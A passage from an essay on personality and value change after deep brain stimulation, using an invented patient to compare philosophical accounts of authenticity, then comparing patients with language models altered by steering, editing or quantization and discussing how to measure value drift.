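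Pugh and colleagues believe that many patients follow the third pattern, as Mr. B. apparently did. In such cases, varying the settings may help identify the cause, especially with newer electrodes that can steer the current in one direction. If a new trait fades while the relief remains, the relief probably did not cause it, and current reaching a neighbouring area is the likelier explanation. Pugh and colleagues expect the trait and the relief to rise and fall together if stimulation of the intended target is responsible. But the two would also rise and fall together if the relief itself caused the trait, so only a change in one without the other does much to identify the cause.

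The ideal comparison group would be patients who had improved just as much without DBS. Pugh and colleagues think such patients would be hard to find, since people usually turn to DBS after other treatments have failed. In Parkinson's disease, patients treated with a levodopa pump are a fairly close match, though Scharfenort and colleagues did not assign patients to the pump or to DBS at random.

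In their rejoinder, Gilbert and colleagues note that on-off tests can miss changes that do not reverse quickly. But their standard of proof is too strict. They write that DBS must be either necessary or sufficient for a change to be its cause, and that otherwise it merely accompanies the change. By that test, smoking would not cause lung cancer, since some non-smokers get the disease and most smokers do not. Stimulation could likewise cause changes in only a few patients, depending on where the electrode sits and what drugs they take.

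Pugh and colleagues think the cause of a personality change matters less than whether the change is morally important. A wife who no longer recognizes her husband has the same problem whether the current or his recovery changed him. This is largely right for a couple deciding about surgery, because they need to know what may happen. It is less convincing once a change has occurred. If stimulation is to blame, doctors can adjust the settings, steer the current or reposition the lead, as Gilbert and colleagues point out. But they can't do much with the stimulator if the couple is struggling with the independence that came with his recovery.

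### Extreme cases and ordinary ones

Bluhm and colleagues object to a different habit among philosophers, who tend to treat dramatic cases, such as a patient who becomes manic or starts gambling, as stronger versions of what many patients go through. Bluhm and colleagues think the two differ in kind. An ordinary patient may have to find new aims after years of fighting an illness, rebuild a marriage or accept that some symptoms will remain. These problems raise questions about support and expectations that a theory designed for mania may not help answer.

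Estimates of risk depend on whether all changes lie on one scale. If they do, a small average shift is a sign of more extreme cases. On a bell curve, for instance, raising the average by a quarter of a standard deviation roughly doubles the share of people more than three standard deviations above the old average, from 0.13% to 0.30%. But if mania arises in a different way, such as current spreading into limbic areas, a reassuring trial average would not rule it out, and a case of mania would not mean that other patients had changed a little.

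The factory supervisor's case does not clearly support either side. The same device apparently produced both his earlier good mood and his mania, but the mania was different in kind because he lost touch with reality.

Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, suggests that ethicists fail to distinguish these cases because they use their concepts too loosely. He adds that Bluhm and colleagues risk the same confusion by grouping authenticity, agency and other concepts under "self-related characteristics".

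### Speculation and the fear of surgery

Gilbert and colleagues give a practical reason for caution. Prospective patients may read or hear about what ethicists write, and if unsupported claims frighten them into delaying or refusing surgery, those who made the claims bear great responsibility. Müller, Bittlinger and Walter had already called the debate about personal identity a threat to patients. Nyholm (2017) replied in *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?* that their criticism might apply to some contributions to the debate but certainly not to all.

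False alarms about personality change can do harm, because refusing DBS can mean years of avoidable disability. But Gilbert and colleagues describe this harm as a possibility and do not estimate how many patients have refused surgery because of such alarms. False reassurance can also do harm. A family that knows to watch for gambling and irritability may call the clinic before the police become involved. Snoek and colleagues add that a rare effect may still matter a great deal if it is serious enough, as a 1% risk of blindness would.

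The rejoinder is more cautious than its title suggests. Gilbert and colleagues recommend an "agnostic view" of whether DBS causes unintended changes, and warn against accepting either answer too quickly. They also ask researchers to tell patients how large such changes are, how long they last and what doctors can do about them.

Pugh and colleagues defend philosophers who write before there are any data. In 2015, when there were no interviews with patients to draw on, some of the group discussed DBS for anorexia by reasoning from what stimulation might do. If it strengthened a patient's control over compulsive wants, it would pose little threat to her authenticity. If it changed how rewarding food felt, regardless of the goals she had set herself, there would be more reason to worry. Such reasoning can help researchers decide what to ask, but it ranks lowest in the hierarchy of medical evidence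 that Pugh and colleagues recommend. They note that de Haan's later interviews about obsessive-compulsive disorder broadly fit their conclusion that the effect on authenticity would not be straightforward. The interviews confirm this only weakly, because almost any mixture of answers would have fitted it.

In *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, Kubu, Ford and Wilt (2021) share the concern about unjustified fear and worry that it could also deprive new trials of funding. They want philosophers, clinicians and scientists to work in a cycle where a conceptual question leads to a study and its results raise the next question. Merner, another member of their team, later led the Cleveland study, which used a similar approach.

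Kubu and colleagues also want researchers to draw more on what experienced clinicians know. Thomson, Segrave and Carter's interviews with 16 clinicians, published as another reply to the review, suggest both the value and the limits of doing so. Clinicians who treated movement disorders had seen personality changes, mostly temporary and often within three months of surgery, but those who treated psychiatric disorders described none. According to Gilbert and colleagues, this was because psychiatric treatment is meant to change the patient's personality, so these clinicians classed what they saw as side effects or as recovery. If a patient became bolder, for example, a Parkinson's clinic might call it a personality change, while a psychiatric clinic might call it a good result.

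### Seven more years of debate

Shaw and colleagues reviewed the ethical literature on brain stimulation from 2014 to 2024. Of the 77 items they included, 65 (84%) were opinion pieces, commentaries or literature reviews, ten were interview studies, and only two were original articles with quantitative data. This literature still contains far more opinion than measurement, much as Gilbert and his co-authors had complained.

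The two reviews are not directly comparable, because Shaw and colleagues also covered other forms of stimulation and selected papers that explicitly discussed ethics. A paper on a behavioural trial such as EARLYSTIM would qualify only if it discussed ethics, so the figure of two greatly understates how much researchers have measured in patients. Few studies define a change that ethicists care about and then measure it before and after surgery.

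## Philosophical accounts of when a changed value is one's own

A husband who complains that his wife became a different person after surgery could mean that the woman he married no longer exists, that she exists but cares about different things, or that the things she now cares about are not really her own. Researchers who want to measure a change that ethicists care about must first know which of these to look for.

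An invented patient helps to distinguish these accounts. Ingrid is a 60-year-old bookkeeper with Parkinson's disease who has always thought it irresponsible to risk money her family might need. A few months after starting STN stimulation, she moves easily, argues with her boss and puts half her savings into a friend's café. She now thinks that playing safe is cowardly and that she wasted years on it. She is delighted with the change, but her husband and daughter want the clinic to turn the stimulation down. Ingrid is not manic. She sleeps well, knows the café may fail, and can explain exactly what she would lose.

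### The same woman with different values

The first question, which philosophers call one of numerical identity, is what makes someone at one time the same individual as someone at another. Pugh describes two kinds of answer. One is animalism, which holds that a person is a living human animal and lasts as long as the animal does. By that standard, Ingrid is obviously the same individual.

Derek Parfit looked instead at psychological links, such as remembering an event, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. He counted the connection over a day as strong if it includes at least half the number of links that hold over every day in nearly everyone's life. A person survives only if overlapping chains of strong connections join the earlier self to the later one. A woman of 60 may share few memories or beliefs with the child she was at six, but each day of her life is strongly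 connected to the next. To break the chain, stimulation would have to cut more than half the usual links in a single day. Ingrid has changed her mind about risk but kept nearly all her other memories, plans and beliefs. Pugh concludes that DBS is highly unlikely to threaten numerical identity on either view.

Because Ingrid is the same woman, she still owes what she owed before surgery and has reason to care about her own pension. Being the same woman also makes it possible for the change to harm her, because, as Pugh points out, someone can suffer from losing features central to who she is only if she still exists.

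In *Is That the Same Person?*, Jecker and Ko prefer to ask about narrative identity when a family wonders who woke up after brain surgery. They argue that narrative identity is closer to what matters to patients and allows a person to persist to a greater or lesser degree. That seems right as an account of what families mean, but it changes the question from whether Ingrid still exists to what she is like.

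Whether someone's values have changed is also a separate question from whether they are her own. A woman who joins a religion after years of thought has new values, and few people would deny that they are hers. The values a man has held since childhood may not be his own if he is only repeating what his parents drilled into him.

A person can have urges that are foreign to them while their values stay the same. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) discuss a 70-year-old man who became hypersexual under STN stimulation and insisted that his partner satisfy him. Each time the urge passed, he recognized that he could not control it and did not want it. Ingrid's case is harder because she approves of what she does.

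### Life stories and the people who have to accept them

The philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that people become who they are by making their lives into a story. *Losing Meaning*, an article on brain interventions and narrative identity, describes how people use such a story to give individual events their significance. For example, Ingrid's investment could be a lapse in one story and a turning point in another.

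Schechtman sets two conditions for a person's story about her life to constitute her identity. The articulation constraint requires that she be able to explain why she acts as she does and how the parts of her life fit together. The reality constraint requires that the story be consistent with basic facts about the world.

For Schechtman, as *Memory-Modulation* summarizes her view, what matters is how the patient changed. Ingrid's new outlook is suspect if it did not come from anything she saw, learned or thought about. She could say that she thought about her life and decided that caution was a mistake, but that explanation is false if the stimulation changed her mind. She could instead credit the stimulation, which may be true, but this gives only a cause for the change, and Schechtman wants a reason.

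Pugh sets out two replies from the philosopher Françoise Baylis. First, a patient can explain the change by pointing out that she agreed to the treatment. Second, if every disruption of a life story threatened identity, falling ill would too, and the claim that DBS threatens identity would be trivially true.

Baylis's second reply is stronger. Ingrid agreed to surgery so that she could walk better, which explains why she has the electrodes but not why she now finds caution cowardly. De Haan and colleagues raise a different problem, that Schechtman's conditions allow too many stories. Ingrid might believe that the electrodes changed her, or that losing her stiffness gave her courage, and the basic facts may be consistent with both. Since researchers often cannot separate these causes, a patient may be unable to tell whether her own story meets the reality constraint.

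Baylis holds that people form their identities in relationships, and that a person's life story can settle who she is only if other people accept it to some extent. Ingrid describes herself as a timid woman who finally became brave. Her friend at the café accepts this account but her husband and daughter do not, so on Baylis's view who she is remains partly unsettled.

This fits how people live, but it lets the family's values influence which values count as Ingrid's. Pugh cites research showing that people tend to see whatever they consider good and moral in someone as part of that person's true self. So even if they agree on every fact, a daughter who thinks the investment foolish will be inclined to blame the stimulation, while a friend who admires it will be inclined to think it shows who Ingrid really is.

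Baylis thinks that DBS is more of a threat to agency, which she understands as the ability to make informed and rational choices that flow from one's intentions and beliefs rather than from manipulation of the brain. This account fits a patient who gambles against his own judgement well, but it fits Ingrid less well, because her choice does flow from her beliefs and the doubt is about where those beliefs came from.

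### The true self, now or over time

Nyholm and O'Neill (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Continuity over Time, and the True Self*, argue that a debate about continuity alone is too narrow, because DBS might also help restore a patient's self. They draw on the everyday idea of a "true self", which separates what is central to a person from what is peripheral. Pugh and colleagues quote their example of a patient who has had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for many years. More compulsions might fit her life story best, but her real self might be better off without that story.

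Nyholm and O'Neill treat the true self as synchronic, meaning that it depends on what a person is like now, not on her history. They also tie it to what she values. On this account, Ingrid's boldness can be her own even though she used to be cautious. If being bold expresses what she cares about today, the treatment may have helped her to be herself.

Pugh and colleagues object that this lets a person check her present values only against those same values, which are what is in doubt. They propose instead that the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that cohere with one another. On their account, to value something is to believe that it is good and that one has reason to pursue it. They take this view of the self from the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom, who argues that such values tend to last because reasons support them, that people can defend them when challenged,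 and that people feel comfortable owning them.

Pugh and colleagues argue that a person can change radically and remain authentic, provided she can make sense of the change through values she already held. Their example is Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, and this persuades him only because he already dreaded such an end. They compare this kind of change to rebuilding a raft at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank but need to stand on others while they do it.

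Whether Ingrid's new outlook is authentic then depends on her past. Suppose she had long admired an aunt who ran a hotel, and had twice drawn up plans for a business and dropped them out of fear. Her boldness would fit values she had held for decades. Suppose instead that her father's debts had ruined the family and she had built her life around never repeating his mistake. If nothing she cared about before surgery gives her a reason to take the risk, her new outlook would not count as authentic, however happy she is with it. The main advantage of this account is that it gives her family and doctors something to investigate besides her present enthusiasm.

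But most people hold many values, some of them in conflict, and a resourceful patient can nearly always find an old value that supports a new choice. Even the debtor's daughter may once have loved sailing in rough weather. Pugh and colleagues describe coherence only roughly, so they give no way to tell how much support is enough.

Pugh and colleagues acknowledge a harder problem in some people with anorexia nervosa, who may have two complete outlooks, each coherent in itself. Any reason to prefer one outlook then comes from one of the two. Nyholm and O'Neill suggest that if only one of them falls within the range of values that people commonly regard as reasonable, it is more likely to express the true self. Pugh and colleagues reply that this could let doctors impose other people's values on a patient in the name of her own authenticity. The suggestion would not help with Ingrid, because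 saving money and opening a café are both commonly regarded as reasonable.

Nyholm and O'Neill reply to their critics in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, which shares its title with the critics' paper. They agree with the critics that the true self is partly something a person finds already there and partly something she makes by choosing. This agreement narrows the dispute but does not settle how much weight her past should have.

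### What a patient's approval can show

The simplest test is to ask Ingrid whether she stands by her new values. Harry Frankfurt holds that a feature of the self is authentic if the person endorses it wholeheartedly. David DeGrazia also requires that she be honest, that she identify with her preference for the life she has chosen, and that she not have come to do so mainly through influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. When her daughter tells her that the current made her bold, Ingrid thinks about it and is grateful for the current, so she passes Frankfurt's test and may well pass DeGrazia's.

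However, when Ingrid reflects on the treatment, she judges it by the values that are in question. She would approve of the stimulation if it had led her to rank adventure above security, and she would also approve if it had only freed her from fear, so her approval can't show which happened. Pugh and colleagues report a related complaint by Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope. A person may want to know which of her desires are authentic so that she can decide which to endorse, and they say a theory on which her endorsement makes desires authentic gives her little help.

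An observer can learn more from a patient's disapproval of a change than from approval. The man who rejected his sexual urges was probably judging them by standards he had held before surgery, so those standards had apparently survived.

Approval before surgery avoids the circle, but it is not automatically more trustworthy than approval afterwards. Even if the surgeon had warned Ingrid that she might become bolder, she would have had to imagine what it is like not to be afraid. She might have welcomed the prospect without foreseeing what would happen to her savings, or dreaded it out of a caution that the disease itself had deepened.

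Prior approval matters more when the patient wants the treatment to change her outlook. Pugh and colleagues imagine a woman with anorexia who consents to DBS because she wants to be rid of her desire for a very low weight. If it works, she can see her new attitude as one she sought, even though she does not know how the current produced it.

How a value changed is another clue to whether it is the person's own. A patient in talk therapy hears reasons she can accept or reject, so she can usually retrace how her view changed. A drug or an electric current can bypass her reasoning, and Pugh and colleagues think this may be why some people who take the antidepressant Prozac feel alienated from their better mood. Others report that the same drug let them find their true selves. A direct physical cause is a reason to look more closely, but it can't show that a value isn't the person's own. Falling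 in love or having a child also changes people's values without persuading them of anything.

Evidence from before the operation is less circular because it does not depend on how Ingrid feels now. If she still has her old business plans, the stimulation did not produce them. People who knew her before she fell ill can also describe what she used to admire or regret, though their memories may be selective. None of this proves that her new ranking is her own.

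### Asking with the device on and off

Doctors can switch a stimulator off, which allows a further check that isn't possible with an upbringing or a conversion. In earlier work, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu proposed that patients reflect on changes in their moods and behaviour both on and off stimulation, to see whether they embrace those changes over time. Meier and D'Sa hope that asking patients about a medical decision in both states will produce more authentic treatment preferences. The clinician has to wait up to a few hours between the two questions for the effect of the current to fade or build up.

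If the two answers match, Meier and D'Sa see no need to look further. That conclusion is premature, because any lasting effect of months of stimulation could shape both. If the answers differ, Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to proceed.

| Way to proceed | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer from the device's usual state | The patient spends most of their time in this state | The settings may have to change later |
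| Follow the latest answer | The patient has had the most time to reflect | The patient may have spent little time in that state |
| Follow the earliest answer | It often comes from the device's usual state | The patient has had the least time and information |
| Show the patient their reasons from the other state and ask again | The two lines of reasoning meet | It takes a lot of time, and the patient still judges from one state |
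| Change the treatments on offer until the answers agree | The conflict disappears | There may be no such treatment, or too little real choice left |

The fourth account comes closest to dealing with the problem of endorsement. Suppose Ingrid has to decide whether to keep her device's present settings. With the device on, she wants to keep them. With it off, she is stiff and anxious, thinks about her savings and asks for less stimulation. The clinic records her reasons word for word in each state and shows them to her in the other. If a reason persuades her in both states, that would be a good sign that it draws on values she holds whether the device is on or off.

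If Ingrid keeps rejecting her other self's reasons, she has no neutral state from which to judge between the two selves. Meier and D'Sa acknowledge this, and add that patients often cannot separate the current's influence from their own reasoning. Switching off the device also does not make Ingrid who she was ten years ago, because she still remembers having been bold.

A clinician could compare both answers with Ingrid's life story but would rarely know it well enough. Her husband would, but he may own half the savings and so have a stake in the answer. The procedure is also less suitable for someone who has DBS for a psychiatric disorder, because an hour without it may bring severe distress or danger.

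Meier and D'Sa avoid choosing between theories of authenticity, and they allow that the authentic preference may be the one a patient expresses under stimulation. Their procedure can reveal that a choice depends on the device, which ordinary consent procedures would miss. A clinic would still need a view about what makes a value someone's own to decide which preference to trust.

### Competent, but perhaps not oneself

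Under the narrower legal test in England and Wales, a patient can make a medical decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice. Ingrid can do all of this with the device on, and the test does not cover where her values came from.

Discussing the Dutch patient who chose the psychiatric ward, Felicitas Kraemer argued that stimulation can force a patient to choose between autonomy and authenticity, because he may not feel like himself in the state in which he decides competently. She also criticized researchers for calling patients' troubles after surgery "social maladaptations". Nyholm and O'Neill read her as saying that becoming more impulsive need not be bad.

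Some philosophers would remove the conflict by counting a decision as autonomous only if it rests on the person's authentic values. Ingrid's competence would then not be enough to make her choice autonomous. This definition may be philosophically right, but it would be dangerous as a clinical rule because relatives and doctors could overrule a competent patient whenever they distrusted her values. Meier and D'Sa insist that competent patients may refuse any change to the device without losing the right to decide.

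How worrying a change is also depends on what has changed. Schechtman is concerned with the process of change. Pugh contrasts this with a proposal by Karsten Witt and colleagues, who look at whether the change affects core attitudes, the ones on which a person's other attitudes rest. Ingrid's caution about money shaped her job, her marriage and her plans for old age, so by this standard her change is serious. Mr. B.'s enthusiasm for Johnny Cash was much more striking, but probably little else in his outlook rested on his taste in music.

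Pugh gives another reason to treat changed values as a special case, even when nobody doubts that the patient is the same individual. A patient who dislikes a trait that stimulation gave her can count it as a drawback of treatment and decide whether better movement is worth it, but a change in her values changes the standards she uses to weigh the drawbacks. Most of the patients de Haan and colleagues interviewed said their values had stayed the same, so such changes may be uncommon.

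Apathy is the clearest example. A patient who loses interest in what used to matter to her may be content to continue the treatment because she does not care about the loss. Pugh and colleagues would give that preference much less weight, especially if she asks for something different when the device is off. Ingrid still cares a great deal, so her wish to keep her settings deserves more respect. But the settings may have helped produce that wish, which gives her doctor good reason to ask about her life before surgery and to suggest, but not impose, a trial at a lower setting.

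## How far patients and language models can be compared

A doctor can ask a patient about her life before deep brain stimulation surgery, but has no copy of her who never had the operation. A developer who changes a language model can usually keep the original and ask both versions the same questions. This comparison is useful only if the answers reveal something that deserves to be called a value.

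### What can stand for a value in a model

A developer can study a model's values without deciding whether it really wants anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the systems people chat with have "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can sensibly be interpreted as that of something with the desire, whatever happens inside it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values more strictly, as a hidden, stable structure of preferences that shows in its judgements across many contexts, so a single answer is weak evidence of them.

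Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a structure by giving 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes. They drew the pairs from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it:

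P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ*² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If *x*'average utility is 1 higher than the alternative's and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. If each variance rises to 2, it chooses *x* only 69% of the time, although its ranking is the same. A rise in variance therefore acts much like a fall in sensitivity among patients playing the picture game.

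A model that chose at random would contradict itself in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, for example by preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. The largest models did so in less than 1% of sets. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. On these questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

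Mazeika and colleagues found that two OpenAI models gave nearly the same rankings when the language, punctuation or labels of the question changed. Other measurements have depended more on how the question was asked. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes models trained on different mixtures of opinionated text. In most cases, listing the possible answers in the opposite order reversed the direction of the apparent change in opinion, probably because the models had learned to favour certain answer labels. A developer who tried only one order could have mistaken a habit of picking option 1 for a change of values. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points across eight framings of the question,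 while others' barely changed.

Researchers can reduce these effects by swapping the order and averaging over several wordings. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses five wordings and also lets the model answer that two values matter equally or that it depends, since a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. But some inconsistency remains even when the wording and order stay the same. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports contradictions in models' moral choices that random variation around a single ranking does not explain. Some models may have several rankings, in which case there is no single answer to whether "the" ranking survived a change.

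### The same model in different situations

Zhang and colleagues asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They paired each question with 625 backgrounds that varied in economic conditions, social norms, local dangers and social hierarchy, then scored the answers on ten values. Scores for power, stimulation and pleasure changed most with the background, while scores for concern about other people hardly changed.

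This stability is some evidence of a lasting standard, but it did not extend to every kind of prompt. In two small models that Zhang and colleagues examined more closely, changing the prompt alone shifted the score for benevolence, which the backgrounds had hardly affected. The backgrounds also described a person's circumstances, so a model may sometimes have answered as that person would.

An ordinary task can change a model's choices too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues with five models and 50 outcomes. They asked for each choice on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The average correlation between the rankings from two settings was 0.96, where 1 means identical, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank reliably between at least two settings.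 For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing the school essay, but for none when writing the news article.

The two results are compatible. A list that runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease will produce a high correlation even if many neighbouring items change places. Trhlik and colleagues also report that the ratio between two outcomes' utilities varied by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair. That figure overstates the usual instability because it divides the largest of five ratios by the smallest. Between two settings, the typical factor was 1.55.

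In a related test of one model's preferences among countries, changing the task produced reliable differences in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%. A developer comparing an original model with a quantized version should therefore use the same task for both, then repeat the comparison in several tasks.

Even a stable ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and used them to predict other choices with 94% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. Other models, which judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake, preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. The writing models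 could have done better, since a direct appeal for effort raised the figure to 76.8%.

A person who would rather save a hundred lives than fifty might still write the same essay whichever number was at stake. The stated consequences did have some effect on the models' writing, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. Still, answers to A-or-B questions are weak evidence of how a model will behave in other work. A developer who has only such answers can report whether the model's choices changed, but should hesitate to say whether its values did.

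### Stimulation beside five ways of changing a model

| Change | Local or diffuse? | Reversible? | Does the rest adapt? | Unchanged copy to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Local current, with effects on distant regions | Partly: the current stops at once, but some effects may last | Yes, over weeks or months | No |
| Activation steering | Local at the chosen layer, then carried through later layers | Yes | Later activations change, but the weights do not | Yes, the same model without steering |
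| Model editing | Usually local, with possible side effects on other answers | Yes, if the developer kept the old weights | No, unless the developer retrains the model | Yes, if the developer kept it |
| Quantization | Diffuse: it rounds weights throughout the model | Only by returning to the original weights | Not with simple rounding, though some methods retrain the model to compensate | Yes, if the developer kept it |
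| Distillation | Neither: the student is a separate model | Nothing to reverse, because the teacher stays the same | The student learns its own weights | Yes, the teacher |
| Architecture conversion | One type of component, often in many layers | Only by returning to the original model | Yes, during retraining | Yes, if the developer kept it |

Steering is the closest counterpart to DBS because both add an adjustable signal at a chosen place and can be switched off. Researchers can therefore test a model with steering on and off, as they test a patient with stimulation on and off. The comparison has fewer complications in a model because no tremor returns when steering stops, and the model starts each test without the memory of earlier answers that a patient may have.

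Patients and steered models differ in at least two ways. A brain may adapt to months of stimulation, as the factory supervisor's may have done, but steering leaves no trace in a new conversation without it. Surgeons choose a target by its position in the brain, and a new taste in music is a side effect, whereas researchers often choose a steering direction because it corresponds to the trait they want to change. If they steer a model towards dishonesty and it lies more, they have learned little about side effects. A closer parallel to Mr. B. would be to steer a model towards shorter answers and check whether it had also become less honest.

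Distillation is least like DBS because it does not alter any part of an existing model. The question is instead whether values passed to a new system, and a student model could give the teacher's answers in training but not elsewhere.

Even with the other operations, it is unclear what corresponds to the patient. Chalmers ties quasi-desires to individual conversations and their memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Developers usually change a model between conversations, so on his view there may be no quasi-agent that persists through the change. Switching to a quantized version of the model halfway through a conversation would be closer to operating on a patient.

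### Replacing parts one at a time

Architecture conversion replaces working parts, which DBS never does. A thought experiment in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) seems to offer reassurance about such replacements. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, until none are left. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the old neuron did, so the neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before and respond in the same way, and so does the whole brain. The same reasoning applies to every later replacement.

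Chalmers wanted to show that conscious experience would survive too. If it faded along the way, at some point a person at a basketball game would reason well and describe the uniforms as bright red, but see only pale pink. He finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. A developer does not need this disputed step to conclude that a model's values survive, if those values are a pattern in its choices and every choice stays the same.

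Replacing the parts slowly does not make the argument stronger. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) points out that if fast and slow procedures produce the same physical result, it is hard to see what the slow one would preserve that the fast one would not. An engineer may still prefer to change one part at a time, because that makes faults easier to find.

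The argument depends on exact replacements, and some philosophers doubt that a chip could replace a neuron exactly. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes Chirimuuta's objection that a perfect equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate". Chalmers can accept this, since he notes that his principle does not apply to a replacement that fails to reproduce the original's organization.

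Exact replacement is easier in software. A programmer can sometimes rewrite a component so that it returns the same numbers for every input, and then the argument works. But quantization and architecture conversion only approximate the original, so the argument does not cover them.

Small errors can grow as they pass through a model. If each of 40 layers adds an error of 1 and shrinks the error it receives by 10%, the final error is about 10. If each layer instead enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the final error is about 443. Each layer adds the same error in both cases, so a developer cannot judge the whole model by testing each part on its own.

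Even a small final error can reverse a close decision. If a model's utilities for two outcomes differ by 2, a shift of 0.2 in one of them won't change which outcome it prefers, but it could if they differ by 0.1. Training a new layer reduces the average error only on the text the developer uses. If honesty never conflicts with pleasing the user in that text, a low average error is little evidence of how the model will handle that conflict. Errors can also fade, so an approximate replacement may not change a model's values, and the developer has to test the finished model to find out whether it did.

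### What patients can and cannot teach about models

Mr. B.'s liking for Johnny Cash is evidence that altering one small part of a mind can shift a preference. It counts against any general rule that preferences are too widely spread through a mind for a local change to affect them. It does not prove that a language model works the same way, but it gives developers a reason to check, and researchers have since steered and edited models to test this.

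Studies of patients also show that an unchanged average can hide changes in both directions, as with impulsive behaviour after surgery. If a model and its quantized version each answer 900 of 1,000 test questions honestly, the quantized version may still have become honest on 60 questions and dishonest on 60 others. To separate real changes from chance, the developer should also run the original model twice and count how many answers differ. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with two models on a task that involved choosing emojis, and got inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions over five runs.

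An altered model, like Ingrid, would judge its new values by those same values, so its approval is poor evidence that nothing changed. The experiments on learning from wins and losses suggest that a model may also keep its ranking of outcomes but follow it less reliably, so developers should measure the two separately. Tests of mathematics or coding can't show that a model's values stayed the same, just as a tremor study that didn't measure personality can't show that patients' personalities did.

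The rate of value change in patients doesn't predict the rate in language models. In the Cleveland study, 8% of patients declined on a characteristic they had feared losing, but that figure depends on their illness, their drugs and the placement of the electrodes. There is also no way to equate a stimulation voltage with the number of bits in a quantized model. Two patients with the same settings may react differently, whereas every copy of an edited model contains the same edit, so an edit that makes the model less honest may affect all of its users at once. Most patients seem to keep their values, but for the same reasons this is no reassurance that modified models will keep theirs.

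A critic could go further and argue that brains and language models have too little in common to support any inference from one to the other. Neurons signal with chemicals, change with use and belong to a body that gets hungry and tired. A language model has no such body, and none of its layers corresponds to the nucleus accumbens. Developers can also experiment on models directly, so they have little need for evidence from patients.

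This objection rules out any inference that depends on how brains work, including predictions about which of a model's values would shift. The lessons about measurement still hold, because they don't depend on shared biology. Someone who weighs themselves twice on a faulty scale won't discover the fault, whether the scale is mechanical or digital. Developers could have learned much of this from other fields, but DBS researchers have also had to deal with patients whose standards may have changed. That problem is easier to handle with a model, because a developer can show the altered version's choices to the original and ask whether it agrees with them, which Ingrid's doctor could not do. The comparison would show where the two versions differ, but not which has better values.

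## Experiments that steer or edit a language model

Researchers study how far a small change to a language model spreads by steering its activations or editing a few of its weights. Others train the model further on a narrow task, which changes much more of the model than an edit does but has produced the most striking cases of behavior changing in unrelated settings.

### What a dose of steering does

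Steering changes the activations *h* at one layer to *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the chosen direction and *α* is the dose. In an invented example, *h* is (3, 1) and *v* is (−0.5, 0.5). Later layers subtract the second activation from the first to get the frank answer's lead over a flattering one, which is 2 before steering. Softmax then converts the lead into a probability.

| Dose (*α*) | Activations | Lead of the frank answer | Chance of a frank answer |
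|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | −2 | 12% |

A large enough dose of steering can reverse a choice, which a fall in sensitivity cannot do. The dose also affects calculations unrelated to flattery, because any later step that uses the second number alone now receives 3 instead of 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so a steering direction can be more selective than in this example, but a large dose is still likely to disturb other calculations.

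The strength of the push depends on the length of *v* as well as on *α*, so *α* means little by itself. *Persona Matters* (2026) treats an *α* of 2 as moderate. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) tries values from −5 to 5, where negative values push the model away from a trait, and reports that the text becomes less coherent at the extremes.

The best-known demonstration dates from 2024, when researchers at Anthropic amplified a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared whenever the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. They put the modified model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model told users who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. The fixation lasted only as long as the intervention, as did Mr. B.'s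 liking for Johnny Cash. But the model brought up the bridge even where it was irrelevant, so the fixation looks more like an intrusive topic than a preference.

### Directions for character traits

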